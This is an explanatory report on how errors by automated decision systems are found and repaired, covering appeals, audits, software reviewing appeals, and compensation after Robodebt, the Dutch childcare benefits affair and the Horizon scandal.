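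Many reversals show that a platform makes many mistakes, but few reversals may mean either that it makes few mistakes or that it rejects nearly every appeal. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation without defining accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it did not overturn on appeal, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The act also does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so there may be no target to compare with the minimum number of mistakes shown by reversals.

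### Review without a complaint

An organisation or its regulator has to look for the errors that nobody appeals against. The simplest way is to review a random sample of decisions. If an agency denies 50,000 claims, checks 1,000 of those denials at random and finds 100 wrong, it can estimate that 8 to 12 percent of all the denials are wrong. The sample includes claims from people who never received a notice or were too discouraged to respond.

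Sampling alone corrects only the errors it catches, in this case 100 out of perhaps 5,000. It can also miss errors that the checkers share with the original decision-makers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, appeals will fail even though the audit looks good. They also cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where quality review of a randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions had no appreciable effect on how often higher courts sent cases back.

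A successful appeal can lead to more corrections if the organisation looks for similar cases. If one person proves that the software counted a late pay cheque as current wages, the agency can search its records for other late pay cheques and review those decisions too. Suppose 60 percent of its wrong decisions have this cause, and the agency finds them all. If the rates of correct review and remedy stay the same as before, it would correct 81 percent of them, and the ordinary appeals process would still correct 7 percent of the rest. In total, the agency would correct about 51 percent of its errors instead of 7 percent.

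Correlated errors can help here, as they did when California stopped Waymo's whole fleet, because one reversed decision can lead the agency to others with the same fault. But the agency has to be willing to look for them. Reversing one decision costs it little, while admitting that the same fault affected thousands of others may be very expensive. A rule could require the agency to state the cause of each error it corrects, search for matching cases, and have an auditor check a sample of the stated causes. Some errors, such as a misjudged medical need, would have no cause that a search could find.

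Groups can also bring cases together. Article 86 of the Digital Services Act lets non-profit organisations challenge removals on users' behalf and requires platforms to prioritise these complaints, though EU DisinfoLab's *Trusted de-flaggers* reports that implementation is lacking. Groups have made more use of the independent bodies. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about posts attacking Roma, migrants and others, and the centre decided against the platform in 84 percent of those it reviewed. A single user could not have shown that so many similar posts were escaping moderation. However, the centre rules on each post separately, even when a group submits hundreds, and does not make general findings about a platform's policy.

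A group claim in court can cover people who never complained, as the Michigan settlement did. Such a claim tends to come years after the harm, and by then it is mostly about compensation.

### Software that handles appeals

The best argument for using software in appeals is that it could reduce the backlog. Some appeals turn on a simple fact, such as whether a payment arrived. If software settled 150 of the agency's 600 daily appeals, staff would have 450 left to decide. They can decide 500 a day, so the backlog would start to shrink. Clearing it would still take two years, but staff would not have to rush their decisions.

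Software can also help people write appeals, which would raise the filing rate, the weakest of the five. But this would lengthen the queue unless the agency could also decide more appeals. If appeals doubled to 1,200 a day and staff could still decide only 500, more than 255,000 would be waiting after a year. Organisations might become less patient with people who complain. YouTube already reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025, according to the blogger's tally.

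The main argument against letting software decide appeals is that it may repeat the original error. Suppose a reviewing model is right 90 percent of the time overall. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first model, it would catch 900 of every 1,000 wrongful denials. But the first model got all of these cases wrong, and a similar model may also get many of them wrong. If it got half wrong, it would catch only 500. Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they used one language model to grade another. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. They tested exam questions rather than appeals, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

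Giving the case to a person doesn't help if that person simply follows the model, as many of the radiologists did. It would be better to show the reviewer the evidence before the model's answer.

One compromise would be to let software grant appeals but not reject them. It could restore a benefit at once when the payment record clearly supports the claimant, and send every other case to a person. Shared errors would then delay people's appeals without taking away their only chance of a fair hearing. The compromise suits decisions where a wrongly granted appeal does little harm, such as a small refund, but it suits moderation less well when a post calls for violence, because restoring the post by mistake could do harm before anyone reviewed it again.

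## How harm is repaired after an automated system fails

A successful appeal can cancel a debt without repairing all the harm it caused. In 2017 Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave when Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan. The debt came from Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The loss left her unable to afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), and a refund could not make up for that missed care.

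### What repair includes

In *Moral Repair* (2006), the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argues that a wrong damages relationships as well as property. People rely on others to share certain standards and enforce them, and someone who has been wronged may stop believing that they do. Repair therefore requires someone to take responsibility, acknowledge the wrong to the victim and reaffirm the standard. If the wrongdoer refuses, the wider community must do so. On this account, an agency that silently returned A$11,500 would have repaired only part of the harm, because de Somerville would still have reason to fear another withdrawal.

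Besides payment, repair after an automated decision can include:

- Correction: the organisation fixes the false record and every copy of it.
- Acknowledgement: it tells the person what happened and that it was wrong.
- Apology: it accepts responsibility and expresses regret.
- Sanction: those who behaved badly face a penalty.
- Change: it alters or retires the system so that the same thing does not happen to others.

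Suppose Maria's bank accepts that she never missed a payment and corrects its own file. A credit bureau may still have the false entry, and other lenders may have refused her because of it. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The bank can do this only if it has kept a list of recipients. Each recipient then has to reconsider any decision it based on the entry. If the bank has used its old records to train a new model, one false entry will have little effect, but thousands of false fraud findings could lead the model to flag the same kinds of people again.

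### What usually follows an AI harm

Organisations are much more likely to comment on a harm than to pay for it. In *What Comes After Harm?*, a 2025 paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public archive of controversies involving AI and automation. They read the incidents and picked out 671 in which the response went beyond words. From a random 200 of these, they developed ten types of response, grouped under four aims. They then used a language model to look for each type in all 1,060 incidents.

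| Aim | Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement (54%) | Statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
| | Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 33.7% |
| | Lawsuit or other legal action | 16.6% |
| Remedy (25%) | Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% |
| | Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 10.8% |
| | Compensation | 6.1% |
| Reform (20%) | Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
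| | Change to law or policy | 7.5% |
| | Permanent shutdown of a product or feature | 4.4% |

The figure for statements includes denials, so it overstates how willing organisations were to admit harm. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The people harmed mostly appear in the data as complainants and plaintiffs, with little say over compensation or changes to the system.

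The 6 percent figure is not the share of deserving victims who receive compensation, because some incidents, such as a photo filter that favoured European features, have no obvious person to pay. The archive also relies mainly on news reports, so it probably misses private settlements, and some lawsuits were still going on when the study ended. When Xiao and colleagues checked the language model's labels against their own on 200 incidents, it was right about the type of response 87 percent of the time and about who was responsible for it 79 percent of the time. Errors of that size seem unlikely to explain why AI companies made statements in 46 percent of incidents but paid compensation in 5 percent.

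### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt, which needed no machine learning, compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with their annual income in tax office records. If the two differed and the person did not supply better evidence, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and recalculate the benefit.

Suppose Leo earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half. The software averages his earnings over the whole year and applies the result, A$1,000 a fortnight, to the 13 fortnights in which he earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the software calculates his entitlement as A$200 a fortnight instead of A$600. This produces a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, although Leo reported everything correctly.

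The benefit rule in this example is invented, but the problem is general. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but not for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year. Anyone with a calculator could have found the error. Robodebt is a poor example of a responsibility gap because the harm came from a human decision to treat an average as proof.

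Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme raised A$1.76 billion in about 794,000 debts against some 526,000 people, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Michael West Media reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. The amount recovered is lower because many people had not paid when the scheme ended.

### Two settlements and a royal commission

In 2019, Katherine Prygodicz and several others began a class action against the government, which had twice pursued her for more than A$14,000. The two sides settled the next year without a trial, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, and to stop pursuing invalid debts, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains. The government also consented to court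 declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

This settlement compensated people for being without their money. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) says that people who had repaid more and waited longer for a refund would get more. The government could calculate the payments from its own records without asking anyone to prove distress or illness, but the formula did not take de Somerville's daughter into account.

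A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then investigated the scheme. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that the ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek quote in their *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. The commission also uncovered evidence the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators.

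In 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the court to let them appeal against the first settlement. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they argued that it was no longer fair given the new evidence. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first sum, without admitting liability. The second settlement covers kinds of harm that the first did not, so the new evidence does not account for the whole difference. Even so, claimants who settle before anyone has established what happened may accept far too little.

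Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new Robodebt settlement on June 23, 2026. The official summary of his judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people had registered, out of the roughly 450,000 it estimates the scheme affected. Those who had not registered by May 2026 will get nothing from the new settlement.

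The claimants will receive only part of the A$475 million. Omni Bridgeway, the company that helped fund the case, sought a commission of A$71.25 million. Deducting that and A$200,000 for the people who led the case would have left about A$404 million, or an average of A$3,200 per registered person. The court halved the commission, and Omni Bridgeway is challenging that decision, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. If the challenge fails and the other half of the commission goes to claimants, the average would rise to about A$3,500.

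Governments can also take back part of a payment through taxes and benefit rules. The Australian government therefore promised in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* to exempt the payments, and said they should begin before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a bill on exemptions in September, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). It is unclear whether payments have begun. On October 21, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still described them as expected, with fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028.

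### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits between about 2005 and 2019, and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. For part of that time, software scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the software's risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and that this was discriminatory.

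The software helped choose whom to investigate, but the law and officials determined what happened next. The tax authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the government, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

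The criteria for compensation also point to officials' conduct. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, explains that assessors look for signs that the tax authority was biased against a parent. These include stopping the benefit without considering the individual case, demanding too many documents, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but it would not have protected a parent who made a small mistake from losing everything.

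The Dutch recovery operation has gone further than Australia's in acknowledging harm to each person. A caseworker listens to the parent's story and writes it down, explains what the government did in each year, and apologises on its behalf if it did wrong. Parents rate this contact as more than satisfactory, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026).

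By the end of 2025, about 69,600 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. The compensation includes 25 percent of the amount they wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year between the first bad news and the final assessment. For a parent who lost €20,000 and waited ten years, these come to €15,000. Each additional year of delay therefore costs the government only €1,000. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000 in total. The average is about €40,400, and the government had paid out more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a list of its answers to members of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

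The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then. The rest covered other forms of repair, such as clearing parents' debts and helping their children, as well as administration.

### The queue for further damages

Parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation can claim more. By June 2026 over 20,000 had done so, and the government expected about 26,000 eventually. These claims originally went through a commission that assesses actual damage, which would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. The government has moved waiting parents to two faster routes and wants to finish paying everyone by the end of 2027.

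That looks ambitious. The routes had settled about 3,300 claims by March 2026, so they would have to settle more than 1,000 a month from then on to deal with all 26,000 in time. One new route, MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), had handled just over 500 parents in its first six months, and about 75 of them had signed a settlement.

Parents can go to court when the recovery agency takes too long, but this has not helped much. By the end of 2025, judges had set the agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The agency can face a financial penalty for missing a deadline, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that such penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The agency had to answer to parents and a court could penalize it, but it still lacked the capacity to decide on time.

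### How long harm and repair take

Repair has taken years in each of these cases and in the British Post Office scandal. Accounting software called Horizon showed false shortfalls at local post office branches, and courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran those branches.

| Case | Main period of harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Interest paid in 2022; individual payments for other harm due to start in mid-2028 |
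| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2005–2019 | Under way since 2020; government aims to finish by the end of 2027 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013–2015 | $20 million settlement announced in 2022 |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | 1999–2015 | Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024; compensation followed |

Centrelink emptied de Somerville's account overnight, but someone in her position who chose an individual assessment could not expect the new compensation before mid-2028, 11 years later.

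Repairing the harm from Robodebt is slow partly because the scheme applied one assumption to everybody and raised around 500 debts a day, while an assessor has to find out how the debt affected each person. The agency's database recorded how much it took and when, but not who missed medical treatment or lost a home. The agency can therefore refund the money about as fast as it collected it, but it has to ask people about everything else, often after they have lost the documents that would prove it.

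Some non-financial repair can also be done for many people at once. The British Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions as a group instead of waiting for hundreds of separate appeals. This probably cleared a few people who were guilty, but it spared many more innocent people years of further delay. An agency could do the same with debts or fraud findings from a system it knows is unreliable.

### Flat payments and individual assessment

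A flat payment is quick and spares people from proving their suffering to the institution that caused it, but it overpays some and underpays others. Suppose three people lost €10,000, €30,000 and €100,000. A flat payment of €30,000 gives the person who lost €10,000 three times their loss, and the person who lost €100,000 less than a third of theirs. Individual assessment could pay each person what they lost, but only if they can produce evidence and the assessor has time to examine it.

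All the recent schemes combine fixed payments with individual assessment. In Britain, people whose convictions Parliament quashed can accept £600,000 or ask for a full assessment. In Australia, the proposed fixed payments were between A$750 and A$1,750 for most people who had paid a false debt. Others could get between A$350 and A$1,000 if they had evidence of a loss beyond the debt. Someone who chooses an individual assessment can claim up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for an injury or psychiatric illness if a doctor supports the claim. They can also claim any financial losses they prove.

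The Australian fund is fixed, so a larger award to one claimant leaves less for the others. If 100,000 of 125,000 claimants took A$1,500 each, they would use A$150 million of the A$404 million originally set aside for claims. The other 25,000 would then get about A$10,000 each on average, however much they had lost. The Federal Court of Australia notice warns that an individual award may be less than the actual loss for this reason. The Dutch scheme has no limit on total payments, which is fairer to parents with large losses but leaves taxpayers with a bill that is hard to predict.

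A government that makes flat payments still has to decide who qualifies. The Dutch government used a quick first test so that it could pay the €30,000 early. The test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. A fast scheme therefore needs a second assessment for the people it turns away.

Compensation may also go to people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received it. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the tax authority stopped after they apparently failed to answer its letters. Many qualified for compensation because the recovery agency could not show that anyone had written to them, but mailing records have since turned up. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the records show that a standard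 letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded. She refused to reassess everyone because it would cause further delay and frighten parents who had been promised certainty.

Nobody knows how much the scheme has overpaid. When members of parliament asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage, the government gave the distribution of payments but no estimate. That is understandable, because an estimate would require the individual assessments that the flat payment was meant to avoid. If the government had set the minimum at €10,000, it would have overpaid less, but more parents would probably have joined the queue for further damages.

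It seems best to first pay a flat sum to everyone identified in the institution's records, and to let people claim more without giving up that sum. The Dutch approach is closer to this than Australia's, which made people register and choose between the flat sum and a claim for more. MijnHerstel also offers standard amounts for particular kinds of loss. Parents who want their actual losses calculated must show that the benefits affair caused them. That burden is reasonable for a very large business loss but harsh for someone trying to show what caused a breakdown 15 years ago, so the standard amounts matter most for harm that leaves little paperwork.

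### Whether a payment is an answer

Robodebt's victims have received refunds and two settlements, and a royal commission investigated the scheme. No official has faced a criminal charge over it, but an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Four who still worked in the public service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, according to SBS. Two former agency heads were responsible for 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not punish them because they had already left. The welfare organisation ACOSS noted that they must disclose the findings if they apply for public service work.

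The royal commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015. Morrison said he had relied on his department's advice and that the advice was wrong.

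One view is that the institution's response is enough. The government designed the scheme, took the money and can pay it back, while each official contributed only a part. Punishing a few officials could turn them into moral crumple zones and let everyone else off. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more than findings against individuals, and the member of parliament Kate Chaney, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), wants stronger regulation of automated decisions in government. Kiener's strict moral answerability also requires explanation rather than punishment. By that standard, a public inquiry with thousands of documents and sworn witnesses is a fairly good answer.

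De Somerville takes the opposite view. She told the news agency AAP that nobody would take accountability or get in trouble, "because that's the culture we're breeding". The government paid with taxpayers' money, at no cost to the officials, and did not admit liability. Justice Beach criticised officials for being "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. If Walker is right that repair has to reaffirm the broken standard, victims may reasonably doubt that the government takes the standard seriously when people who broke it can avoid a penalty by retiring.

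An institution that only pays compensation has not answered for the harm, because it has not explained what happened. When the harm came from many small failures, the institution can give that explanation itself, and it is hard to see what victims would gain from punishing one person. But deliberately misleading an ombudsman is one person's act, and it keeps the people harmed waiting longer for an answer, so it seems wrong for the institution to answer for it with public money.

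Getting officials to explain what they did can make it harder to punish them. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Such protections help investigators get answers from people who might otherwise stay silent to protect themselves, so victims may learn more. The conflict is less of a problem for workplace penalties, which require less proof than a conviction. Australia could extend these penalties to former public servants, for example by making them repay a bonus, without giving up the explanations its inquiries obtained.
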